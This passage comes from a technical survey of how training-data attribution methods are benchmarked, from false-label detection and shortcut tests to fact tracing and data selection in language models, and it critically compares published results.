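Even true influence may not reliably identify false labels. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) flipped 20% of the labels in three two-class datasets. It then trained the finished model for one more epoch, leaving out one example at a time, and ranked the examples by the measured effects, without using an attribution method. The ROC area for finding the flipped labels was 0.995 for film-review sentences (SST-2), 0.758 for credit records (FICO) and 0.627 for census records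 (Folktables).

The paper concludes that these effects are aligned with false-label detection. That is fair for the film reviews, but on the census records a method that estimated the effects perfectly would score only 0.627. A method could score higher only by getting some of the effects wrong, so the test is a poor measure of accuracy on that dataset, even if a method that beats 0.627 is useful for cleaning the data.

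The simplest alternative to self-influence is to sort the training examples by their loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) prefers self-influence because it has a better theoretical basis, but the two can be almost the same thing. For TracIn on the last layer with one checkpoint, self-influence is proportional to

$$\lVert r\rVert^2\,\lVert f\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the example's features and $r$ is the model's probabilities minus the label, written as a one for the labelled class and zeros elsewhere. With two classes, $\lVert r\rVert^2 = 2(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the labelled class. The loss is $-\log p$. Both fall as $p$ rises, so if all the feature vectors have the same length, self-influence and loss put the examples in exactly the same order. A false-label benchmark needs the loss as a non-attribution baseline, because a high score may show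 only that the method has found the examples the model fits badly.

### Why cosine scores fail the false-label test

Grad-Cos can't rank examples by self-influence because every example's self-influence is 1. Any other score defined as a cosine has the same problem, including the cosine similarity of representations and *relative influence*, a version of influence functions that divides out the lengths of the (Hessian-adjusted) gradients.

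There are at least two ways to avoid the problem. quanda can rank the training set by combining the scores from many test queries instead of using self-influence. Another is to compare each example's self-influence with the highest scores, as *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) does by dividing it by the sum of the scores of the top-ranked training examples.

This division would also break the ties in Grad-Cos. Suppose the ten top-ranked examples for a typical image are the image itself and nine others with cosines of 0.9. Its normalised score is $1/(1+8.1)\approx 0.11$. An image with a false label might have no close matches. If its other nine cosines were 0.3, its score would be $1/(1+2.7)\approx 0.27$. But the user has to choose how many examples to include in the sum, and has no direct way to do so without already knowing some of the false labels. The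 paper found that 10 worked best for a ResNet-18 and 100 for a vision transformer.

### Merged classes

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* introduced both the subclass test and the simpler same-class test. For the subclass test, the researchers randomly divided each dataset's classes into two groups and trained a network to tell the groups apart, so cats might share a label with trucks. They grouped the classes at random to avoid favouring methods that suit a particular grouping.

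Random groups also make the test's assumption more likely to hold. Cats and trucks have little in common, so the network has to learn them separately. If the merged class contains only cats, the network can rely on features that all cats share and is less likely to learn to tell the kinds of cat apart. quanda supports both designs, and its MNIST tutorial uses random groups.

The table gives average success rates over image, text and tabular datasets. The last column shows whether each method passed the model randomisation test.

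| Method | Same class | Same subclass | Randomised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | 0.615 | 0.644 | Failed |
| Cosine of last-layer representations | 0.888 | 0.636 | Passed |
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 | Passed |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 | Passed |
| Fisher kernel | 0.226 | 0.180 | Passed |
| Grad-Dot | 0.701 | 0.403 | Passed |
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.753 | Passed |

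On subclasses, comparing raw inputs worked twice as well as influence functions, even though it ignores the model. The main cause was the length of the gradients. An inner product is the cosine between two vectors multiplied by both their lengths. If the right training image has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query's gradient, it scores lower than an unrelated image with a gradient of length 20 and a cosine of 0.05, because $20\times0.05=1$ is more than $1\times0.9=0.9$. Influence functions, Grad-Dot and the Fisher kernel (a related gradient method) kept returning the same few images with very long gradients, whatever the class of the query. Relative influence, which removes the lengths, scored 0.659, compared with 0.309 for influence functions.

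That is a defect in an explanation for users, but not necessarily an attribution error. An unusual training image with a large gradient may well affect many predictions, and removing it may change them more than removing any lookalike would.

Grad-Cos, for its part, passes the same-class test largely because of how it is defined. For logistic regression, the score of a training example $(x',y')$ for a query $(x,y)$ is

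$$\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x'),$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are again the probabilities minus the labels. With two classes, the first factor is exactly 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. Pixel brightness is never negative, so for images the second factor isn't either, and an example with the query's label comes out on top whether or not it influenced the model. The subclass result is more informative. The first factor did no better than chance on that test, so the 0.753 depends on the rest of the gradient.

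### The yellow box and the pandas

Tiny ImageNet has 500 training images per class, so the yellow box appears on about 100 of some 100,000 images. With so few boxed images, the area under the ROC curve would be misleading. Suppose a method ranks 1,000 ordinary images first, then all 100 boxed ones. Its ROC area is 0.99, although a user would have to look through 1,000 irrelevant images to reach the first boxed one. Bareeva and colleagues therefore use the area under the precision–recall curve, which is only about 0.05 in this example.

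Random scores would get about 0.001, but that baseline is too easy to beat. A method that listed all the pomegranates in random order, without using the box, would score about 0.2, because a fifth of them have the box. In the panda test, listing everything labelled "basketball" would score about 0.29, since 200 of those 700 images are sketches. A score has to be well above these figures to show that a method found the planted cause and not just the right label.

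The shortcut test is also invalid if the network never learned the shortcut. If the network recognises a boxed pomegranate by the fruit, the correct attribution is to pomegranates in general, but a method that found them would get a low score. quanda therefore lets testers leave out queries where the shortcut probably had no effect. The best queries are boxed photographs of something else, such as a bus, that the network classifies as a pomegranate with the box and as a bus without it.

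The panda test has a firmer causal basis, because nothing else in the training data connects drawings of pandas with basketball. Another example, in quanda's documentation, adds handwritten zeros from MNIST to CIFAR-10. But the 200 sketches in the panda test act much like duplicates, so a method that predicted leave-one-out effects perfectly would give them all scores near zero and could rank an unrelated photograph above them. The test is therefore better suited to methods that measure training contribution or resemblance than to methods that measure removal effects.

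In both tests, the planted examples look like the queries, which makes it hard to separate cause from resemblance. Line drawings on a white background stand out among photographs, and a search based on raw pixels might find them without any model. Separating the two requires *decoys*, which are training examples that look like the planted ones but didn't cause the behaviour.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) includes decoys in data for fine-tuning language models. One of its datasets has 4,000 clean records, 500 harmful records with a trigger, and 500 benign records with a trigger. A search for the trigger would find both kinds, so a method has to do more than match words to rank the harmful records first. Another dataset has 500 records with wrong answers and 500 with the original answer but an explanation taken from a different record. Testers can use it to check whether a method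 distinguishes the two kinds of damage.

### Image generators with known exemplars

Most researchers lack the compute to train a large image generator even once, let alone hundreds of times. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) instead introduced a known cause after the main training. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, on one or a few chosen images, called *exemplars*. Each run took about six minutes. They then used the fine-tuned model to generate images of the exemplar's subject or in its style, and treated each generated image as a query.

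The dataset contains more than 18,000 fine-tuned models and over 4 million images generated with them. Of the models, 6,930 learned an object from a single photograph, and 11,362 learned an artistic style from about seven images on average. For each generated image, a method had to find the model's training exemplars among a million other images from LAION, the kind of web collection that Stable Diffusion was trained on. The main metric was recall at 10, the share of a query's exemplars that appear in the top ten results. Random guessing would score about 0.00001.

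All the methods they tested compare image features, and none estimates influence from gradients. They tested each set of features unchanged, then again with an added linear layer trained on part of their own dataset. The table shows the average recall at 10 over the test sets.

| Features | Objects | Objects, after tuning | Styles | Styles, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (trained without labels) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
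| ViT (trained to classify images) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CLIP (trained on images and captions) | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| SSCD (built to detect copies) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ALADIN (built to compare styles) | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The specialised features did worse than the general ones. Even on styles, the general features beat ALADIN, which was designed to represent style. Part of the gap between objects and styles comes from the metric. The models trained on well-known painters had about 12 exemplars each, and a top-ten list can include at most 10 of 12, which limits recall to 0.83. Recall also varied with the prompt. For object classes kept out of the tuning data, DINO's recall before tuning was 0.85 with everyday descriptions but 0.57 when the prompt asked for a medium such as watercolour. Wang and colleagues point out that a charcoal picture of a bird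 could reasonably be traced to charcoal drawings or to photographs of birds.

Fine-tuning on the exemplar did change the generator, so the benchmark has a real cause. But one control experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that features can score better on the benchmark without learning much about causes. They tuned the features on pairs of images in which Stable Diffusion, with no fine-tuning, had generated the second image from a caption of the first. CLIP's recall rose from 0.271 to 0.359, compared with 0.363 after tuning on the same amount of real benchmark data. Tuning on images that merely matched in content therefore gave nearly all of the gain for CLIP, and a little over half for DINO.

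Images from the original training still shape the output, so the exemplars aren't its only cause. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated photographs to see whether the results carry over to larger training sets. Features that did well on the main benchmark mostly did well here too, but the relationship was weaker with 1,000 photographs. Even 1,000 is far fewer than the hundreds of millions of images in a full training set.

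*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) used the benchmark to test a method that makes the generator unlearn a generated image, then looks for the training images it has also forgotten. On 400 queries, the method matched the tuned features on objects and clearly beat them on styles. D-TRAK, another attribution method, came second on styles but did worse on objects. The paper describes the benchmark as the only practical one for large text-to-image models at the time, but notes that it may not generalise to larger training sets.

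### Checks that need no known cause

Some checks only detect signs that a method is broken. The model randomisation test correlates a method's scores under trained weights with its scores under random weights. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, the raw-input methods failed this test with a correlation of exactly 1. Similarity over all of a network's hidden layers was a less obvious failure. Its correlation was near zero on some datasets but above 0.7 on MNIST and on a table of vehicle measurements, probably because layers with random weights still keep similar inputs close together. A method can therefore use the model's internal values and still depend mostly on the input, and a tester who tried only one dataset might not notice.

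Passing the test shows only that the weights affect the scores. The Fisher kernel passed, but the training example it ranked highest shared the query's class only 23% of the time.

*Top-K cardinality* measures how varied the top-ranked examples are across queries. It can detect a method that returns the same few examples every time, as the gradient methods did with images that had large gradients. But a random ranking would also score very well. With 200 queries, the top 10 images for each, and 100,000 training images, it would fill the 2,000 places with about 1,980 different images and score 0.99.

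Low variety can also be correct. If all 200 queries are boxed images that the network classifies as pomegranates, they share the same 100 or so planted causes. A method that scores perfectly on the shortcut test would fill all 2,000 places with those images, so its top-K cardinality would be at most about 0.05.

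## Tracing facts in language models

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) requires hundreds of retrained models, which is possible for GPT-2 but not for a language model with billions of parameters. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of attribution tests for language models, calls it infeasible to scale retraining tests much further. The usual substitute is *fact tracing*, in which an attribution method must find the training documents that taught a language model a fact. The test needs only one trained model and a list of the documents that support each fact. As with planted causes in images, somebody has to draw up that list in advance, and the model may have learned the fact from documents that aren't on it.

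### Recall and mean reciprocal rank

Fact tracing borrows its metrics from document search. *Recall at k* is the share of a query's supporting documents that appear in the top $k$ places of a method's ranking. The *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) depends only on the highest-ranked supporting document. If $\text{rank}_q$ is its place for query $q$, then over a set of queries $Q$

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}.$$

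MRR and recall can rank methods differently. Suppose a fact has four supporting documents, and a method ranks them 1st, 40th, 60th and 90th. Its reciprocal rank is 1, but its recall at 10 is only 0.25. Another method that ranks them 2nd to 5th has a reciprocal rank of 0.5 and a recall at 10 of 1. MRR suits a user who wants one piece of evidence for an answer, while recall suits a user who wants every document behind it.

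For a fact with 83 supporting documents, recall at 10 can't exceed 0.12. Some benchmarks therefore set $k$ to the number of supporting documents, so that a perfect ranking always scores 1.

### FTRACE and the lead of a word search

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues built FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for this task. They tested which facts a pretrained language model got wrong, then fine-tuned it on sentences stating those facts. If the model gets a fact right afterwards, it should have learned it from those sentences.

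One version, FTRACE-TREX, uses sentences from encyclopedia abstracts, annotated with the facts they state. Each training example hides the subject or object of a fact, and the model has to fill it in. The queries are template sentences about the same facts, also with a blank. There are about 1.56 million training examples and 31,479 queries, with an average of 83 supporting examples per query. Many sentences state several facts, so a sentence can support a query even if the blank in the training example is about another fact. Akyürek and colleagues therefore rank whole sentences, scoring each by its highest-scoring blank.

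Scoring every example for every query took too much compute, so the methods ranked only a small set of candidates. This set always contained the true supporting examples plus some *distractors*, examples that don't support the answer. A method that would rank many unrelated sentences at the top of the full training set may still score well if few of those sentences are candidates. Results from this test therefore aren't comparable with results from ranking a whole training set.

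The labels are also less certain than they look. A model that gives the right answer 10% of the time has arguably learned the fact in part already. Fine-tuning then changes little, so gradient methods have little to detect, a problem Akyürek and colleagues call *saturation*. A model could also infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu, but the annotations mostly cover literal statements.

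The other version, FTRACE-SYNTH, avoids both problems by using 5,000 numbered entities with random relations between them. Each entity has four names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", and the relations have several wordings, so a supporting example may be phrased differently from the query.

On FTRACE-TREX, BM25 found the supporting sentences better than gradient methods or representation similarity did, even after Akyürek and colleagues tuned the choice of layers and checkpoints and extended TracIn to account for the optimizer's momentum. On FTRACE-SYNTH, the attribution methods were much more competitive, especially when the wording varied. Akyürek and colleagues take BM25's lead as a sign of how much the attribution methods could improve. It could equally mean that the test measures something other than attribution, since the labels mark sentences that state a fact, whether or not the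 model learned it from them.

### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) separate these two properties in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They developed TrackStar, a gradient method, and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and a pretraining corpus of over 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With $\phi$ for a compressed gradient, the score of a training document $z_i$ for a query $z$ has the form

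$$\frac{\big(R^{-1/2}\phi(z_i)\big)^\top \big(R^{-1/2}\phi(z)\big)}{\lVert R^{-1/2}\phi(z_i)\rVert\;\lVert R^{-1/2}\phi(z)\rVert}.$$

The matrix $R$ records how large gradients typically are in each direction. Multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks the directions in which most documents have large gradients, and the division removes the remaining differences in length.

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, whereas TrackStar was better at finding passages that influence the model's prediction. Some influential passages state the fact, but others only strengthen the model's expectations about a type of relation or a common name. For example, a passage about several people born in Warsaw could make "Warsaw" a more likely answer to a question about Marie Curie without mentioning her. The gap between stating a fact and influencing the prediction narrowed as models grew and were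 trained on more text.

The correct ranking again depends on the purpose. BM25 may be enough for checking whether an answer has a source, because that requires finding passages that state the answer, but changing the answer requires finding the passages that influenced it.

The influence measure is also biased. Chang and colleagues used the tail patch test, which adds a training step on the retrieved passages instead of deleting them. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, gradient methods predicted the effects of extra training steps much better than the effects of deletions, so a method could do well on the tail patch test and still predict poorly what deleting the passages would do. On the LDS, which involves deletions, Quirke and colleagues measured 0.18 for TrackStar and 0.26 for EK-FAC on GPT-2. They consider TrackStar's lower score consistent with how strongly it compresses the gradients.

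### Swapped facts in DATE-LM

Jiao and colleagues designed their factual task to remove BM25's advantage by teaching models false facts. They took questions whose answers were one of 20 entities and, in half of each entity's training examples, replaced the entity with another, such as Microsoft with Google. The training set has 5,473 examples, including 3,000 unrelated facts.

The queries are held-out questions that the fine-tuned model answers with the swapped entity in all five test runs. For example, the model might answer "Google" when asked who developed a certain Microsoft product. The supporting documents are training examples with the same swap. Unaltered Microsoft examples also resemble the question, so matching its wording is no longer enough to identify the examples that caused the answer. Each table cell gives recall at 50, then MRR. LESS is a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning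 data that also uses cosine similarity.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.31 / 0.77 | 0.24 / 0.68 | 0.31 / 0.83 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.38 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.97 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.47 / 0.77 | 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.23 / 0.30 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.97 |
| LESS | 0.50 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.81 | 0.49 / 0.99 |
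| EK-FAC | 0.47 / 0.77 | 0.49 / 0.88 | not run |

Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines is true of Grad-Cos but too strong as a general claim. On the largest model, Grad-Dot did worse than BM25 on both metrics, and similarity of representations, which they count as a baseline, practically tied with Grad-Cos. BM25's MRR of around 0.7 to 0.8 shows that the swaps reduced the word overlap without eliminating it.

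The smaller models provide few queries. Pythia-1B gave the swapped answer to 9% of the roughly 275 held-out questions, which leaves at most about 25 queries, so a difference of a few hundredths in its column could easily be chance. Llama 3.1-8B gave the swapped answer to 44%, which leaves up to 120. Recall at 50 has a ceiling here as well. Each entity has about 62 altered examples on average, so if they all count as support, even a perfect ranking would miss some of them for the larger groups. This may partly explain why LESS found only half of the supporting documents on Llama 3.1-8B despite a nearly perfect MRR.

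### CATT: changing one property at a time

BM25 was ahead of the gradient methods on FTRACE-TREX but behind most of them in DATE-LM. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that these benchmarks differ in their training data, queries and tasks all at once, so it is impossible to tell which difference matters. They designed the *Controlled Attribution Benchmark* (CATT) to vary these properties separately, and fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on two kinds of invented facts.

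*Function bindings* are facts such as "f7 returns v7 for every input". Both names are new entries in the model's vocabulary, so the model can't have learned the connection during pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another language model, wrote the documents in seven styles, including a tutorial, a test suite and a cheat sheet. A query reads "The output of f7(67) is", and the correct continuation is v7. The supporting documents never contain the phrase "the output of" or any input from 1 to 100, so the model can't answer by repeating a sentence it has seen.

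*Routing rules* assign everyday objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. For luggage, the rule might be that anything with a red strap goes to Birch. Each object has four yes-or-no properties, only one of which determines the queue. Each document states the rule and gives eight worked cases. The query uses a new noun for the object ("valise" instead of "suitcase") and a combination of properties that appears in none of the documents.

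Yu and colleagues varied three things:

- **Documents per fact** ranged from 1 to 50. The routing rules started at 3, because models trained on one document per rule answered little better than chance.
- **Distractors** were either absent or as numerous as the supporting documents. They exist only for the functions. Each is a single line in the exact format of the query, such as "The output of g7(42) is v7", about a function that no query mentions.
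- **The number of facts** was 25, 50 or 100.

The larger datasets contain the smaller ones, so adding documents never changes the existing ones. Three models were trained on each dataset, differing only in data order. The metric is recall at $N$, where $N$ is the number of documents per fact. A random ranking scores 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. The table shows results for 50 facts, using each method's usual way of scoring documents.

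| Method | Functions, 1 document | Functions, 10 documents | Functions, 50 documents | Functions, 50 documents and distractors | Rules, 50 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, gradients shrunk to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRAK, gradients shrunk to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
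| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rises from 1 to 50, while EK-FAC's falls from 0.70 to 0.45. Much of TRAK's drop comes from its settings, since the version that keeps more of each gradient still reaches 0.51 at 50 documents. Recall may also fall because each document contributes less to the model's learning of a fact. Every model trains for roughly 1,000 steps and sees each fact about equally often, so it reads each document 200 times when there is one per fact but only 4 times when there are 50.

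BM25 does well because the name f7 appears in the query and all its supporting documents, and nowhere else. The rules have distinctive property words that serve the same purpose. This explains much of the conflict between benchmarks. BM25 succeeds when the query and its supporting documents share a word that other documents lack. In DATE-LM, by contrast, the unaltered examples share many of the query's words without causing the model's response to it.

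With distractors, nearly all the gradient methods fail. EK-FAC averages 0.06 over the different numbers of documents. Yu and colleagues treat the distractors as irrelevant to the queried facts, but each one ends in the same answer as the fact it accompanies. "The output of g7(42) is v7" could well make the model more likely to continue "The output of f7(67) is" with v7, and it is also the kind of document that teaches the query's format. A method that ranks it highly may therefore be detecting a real influence, but the benchmark counts this as an error because the document doesn't state the fact. Only retraining without the distractors would show whether they influence the model's answer.

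Yu and colleagues report that the number of facts has less effect than the number of documents or the distractors. That holds for most methods, but with 10 documents per function, EK-FAC scored 0.62 with 25 facts, 0.67 with 50 and 0.22 with 100. This drop is larger than EK-FAC's drop between 1 and 50 documents per fact.

### Evidence in a few tokens

Yu and colleagues split each document's score into one term per token to find out why the gradient methods fail. A document about f7 has roughly 240 tokens, and only a few of them indicate what f7 returns. The usual loss, *cross-entropy*, averages the prediction errors over all the tokens, so these few make up a small part of the score.

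Cross-entropy also gives these tokens little weight. Its gradient on a token is $1-p$ times that of the *log-odds loss*, which is TRAK's margin with the sign reversed, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token. The query's factor doesn't change the ranking, but the factor varies between tokens in the training documents. A well-trained model predicts v7 with near certainty in a document about f7. If $p=0.99$, this token, which states what the model has learned, has a factor of only 0.01, while an irrelevant, unpredictable word with $p=0.3$ has a factor of 0.7.

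Yu and colleagues instead compute the training documents' gradients with the log-odds loss and score each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one routing example, the names of objects scored highest under cross-entropy, and a supporting document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Switching to the log-odds loss gave the names of the queues the highest scores and raised the document to 12th.

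The next table separates the effects of the two changes. It gives recall averaged over the different numbers of documents per fact.

| Task and method | Cross-entropy, average | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, average | Log-odds, sum | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors, Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
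| Functions with distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rules, Grad-Dot | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Together, the two changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. The table also suggests that averaging contributes less to the problem than the diagnosis implies. For functions without distractors, the new loss alone raises Grad-Dot from 0.07 to 0.99, even with averaging over every token.

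Averaging hurts rankings more when there are distractors because documents differ in length. Suppose a 240-token supporting document has five tokens that score 8 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.17. A 12-token distractor with one token that scores 4 and the rest 0 averages 0.33 and ranks higher. Summing the scores gives 40 for the supporting document and 4 for the distractor, and averaging only the top ten scores gives 4 and 0.4, so both methods rank the supporting document first. In the table, summing achieves most of the improvement that top-ten scoring does.

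TRAK also struggles with distractors because it gives less weight to documents that the model already predicts well. The models had practically memorised the supporting documents, so those documents had weights below 0.01, while the distractors had weights of about 0.2. This gave distractors a starting advantage of at least 20 times. TrackStar stayed at 0.13 even with both changes. Yu and colleagues suspect that its division by gradient length favours short documents, but haven't tested this.

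Users can't easily tell how many tokens to keep, because they don't know the supporting documents in advance. CATT is also a weak test of the new loss, which came from an experiment where dropping TRAK's weighting improved the results. If that experiment used CATT data, as seems likely, part of the improvement may be specific to this benchmark.

### Removing the documents and retraining

Yu and colleagues therefore also ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, following Park and colleagues. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, and picked 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. The annotations list 11,522 supporting examples for these facts, about 0.7% of the training set. Yu and colleagues used each method to rank the whole training set for every fact, then removed the method's 11,522 highest-ranked examples, taking from each fact's list in turn. They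 then fine-tuned the pretrained model again on the remaining examples, with eight seeds.

Models retrained on all the data answered 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from that average. The last two columns refer to the log-odds version of the gradient methods, with all tokens included.

| Method that chose the examples | Drop, published version | Drop, log-odds | Share of annotated examples removed | Drop on other facts of the same kinds |
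|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | 24% | 12 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 27% | 15 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 22 | 17% | 8 |
| BM25 | 15 | does not apply | 76% | 2 |
| The annotations themselves | 9 | does not apply | 100% | 1 |

The new loss increased TRAK's drop from 8 to 40 points and also helped the other two methods. This is better evidence than the CATT results because the data is real text and the measure is the effect of removal. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference here, at most six points in either direction, so the data seems to affect how concentrated the evidence is.

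The bottom row is the strongest evidence against using fact tracing to test influence. Removing every sentence that states one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. A method with perfect recall on FTRACE-TREX would choose exactly these sentences, so it would do worse on the removal test than TRAK, which has a recall of about a quarter. According to Yu and colleagues, Park and colleagues had found the same pattern, in which BM25 retrieved the annotated sentences far better than TRAK, but removing TRAK's selection had a larger effect.

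The last column shows that removing the influential examples also made the model forget other facts that involve the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces. This suggests that some of the examples teach the model how to answer a type of question. The drop on the 50 chosen facts was still about three times as large, so the rankings weren't picking out only general examples. BM25 and the annotations had only three retraining seeds each, so the difference between their drops of 15 and 9 could be noise, but the gap between 9 and 40 is much too large to be noise.

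### Invented facts as a stand-in for pretraining

CATT avoids the weak labels of FTRACE-TREX because pretraining can't have taught Qwen what f7 returns. But unlike in pretraining, its models train only on a small set of documents, repeated between 4 and 200 times. This also harms the model. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 11.1%, Qwen's accuracy fell from 49.5% to 33.9% after it learned the routing rules, to 31.5% after the functions, and to 19.7% after the functions with distractors.

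A method that works on a small fine-tuned model may not work on one whose training data contained a fact only a few times among billions of other sentences. The saturation that the log-odds loss corrects is probably strongest after many passes over the same documents. Chang and colleagues also found that influence matches explicit support for a fact more closely in larger models, so it is risky to apply conclusions from small fine-tuned models to them.

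Another difference is that f7 and v7 are new vocabulary, so training on the functions adjusts their internal representations as well as a set of parameters added to the rest of the network. The gradient methods use only the added parameters, so they miss whatever the model learned about f7 by changing its representation. This problem wouldn't arise with facts made of ordinary words.

*A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) provides more natural invented text, with documents that read like web pages about fictional events and questions and answers about them. The dataset was built to distinguish forms of memorisation, and the paper describes how hard it is to make such text realistic. Bergson also includes a synthetic fact dataset and a generator for producing more. Its `recall` command reports recall and MRR for retrieving documents that logically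 entail a fact. Quirke and colleagues describe this as a proxy for models that are too large to retrain many times. Entailment depends on what a document states, so these scores don't directly measure the document's effect on the model. For their own comparison of methods, Quirke and colleagues used the LDS on GPT-2.

Every answer in CATT is also a single token. A method could handle such answers well but fail to attribute the parts of a longer text to the right documents. For example, a model's explanation of how a treaty came about might take several paragraphs and draw on different documents at each point. The routing rules have only two possible answers, which makes the ground truth even less clear. Documents about fruit may make "Birch" a more likely answer to a question about luggage, which could be one reason gradient methods do so much worse on the rules than on the functions.

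Finally, BM25, which searches for shared words, still solves most of CATT. Even with both changes, the best gradient methods only match BM25 on functions without distractors, and on the rules EK-FAC reaches 0.55 against BM25's 1.00. The gradient methods score slightly higher than BM25 only when there are distractors. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for datasets where word overlap is not a reliable shortcut. They already have some of the material for such a dataset, because they kept certain synonyms, such as "ripped" for "torn", out of the training documents when they generated the routing rules. However, the queries still use the documents' own property words.

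## Tests by practical use: choosing data and filtering harmful examples

Many people who compute attribution scores want to improve a model, for example by training it on more useful data or by removing harmful examples. A benchmark can test this directly by using the scores in this way and measuring whether the model improves. This kind of test doesn't need a complete list of causes or hundreds of retrained models, but its result also depends on how the tester uses the scores.

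Jiao and colleagues built DATE-LM, which also includes the swapped-facts task, around practical uses of this kind. Each task has three stages:

1. The attribution method scores every training example for every member of a *reference set*, a small set of queries that represents the tester's goal.
2. A fixed rule uses the scores to select a subset of the training data. It takes either the highest-scoring examples or a random sample that favours high scores.
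3. DATE-LM evaluates the subset, either by checking whether it contains the intended examples or by training a model on it and testing the model.

Someone with a new method only has to supply the scores. DATE-LM provides the trained models and the code for the other stages, so every method goes through the same selection and training.

### Choosing pretraining data

For the pretraining task, Jiao and colleagues drew a million passages of 2,048 tokens each from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. Each method selected a tenth of the passages. The reference set came from LAMBADA, a test in which a model guesses the last word of a passage.

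Pretraining a new model for every method would take too much compute. Jiao and colleagues instead trained one Pythia-1B model on FineWeb and saved it after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Each run continued training from one of these checkpoints for 200 steps, about one pass through the selected passages. They then scored the resulting model on seven tests of science knowledge, reading and common sense. The table gives average accuracy in percent, along with the compute for selection and training relative to random selection.

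| Selection method | From 10,000 steps | From 30,000 steps | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Similarity of representations | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Grad-Cos | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Educational-value classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

MATES trains a small language model to predict how much one training step on a passage would lower the loss on the reference set. The classifier in the last row rates how educational a passage is, without using LAMBADA or the model being trained. Grad-Cos needs 11 times the compute because it calculates a gradient for each of the million passages, ten times as many as the model then trains on.

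Every method beat random selection, but the order among them is unreliable. Retraining with another seed changes an average by up to 0.1, and four of the methods differ by at most 0.13 at the later checkpoint. At the earlier checkpoint, 60% to 75% of each method's gain came from a single test, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions. The model trained on random passages answered 52% of those questions correctly, hardly better than guessing.

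Even perfect estimates of influence on LAMBADA might not have beaten the classifier. Jiao and colleagues tried selecting passages by the measured effect of training on each one for a single step, instead of MATES's prediction of that effect. This method scored 50.36 at the later checkpoint, against 50.63 for the classifier. A likely reason is that LAMBADA is a poor stand-in for the seven tests. Four of them ask science questions, and the classifier's largest leads over this method were on two of those four.

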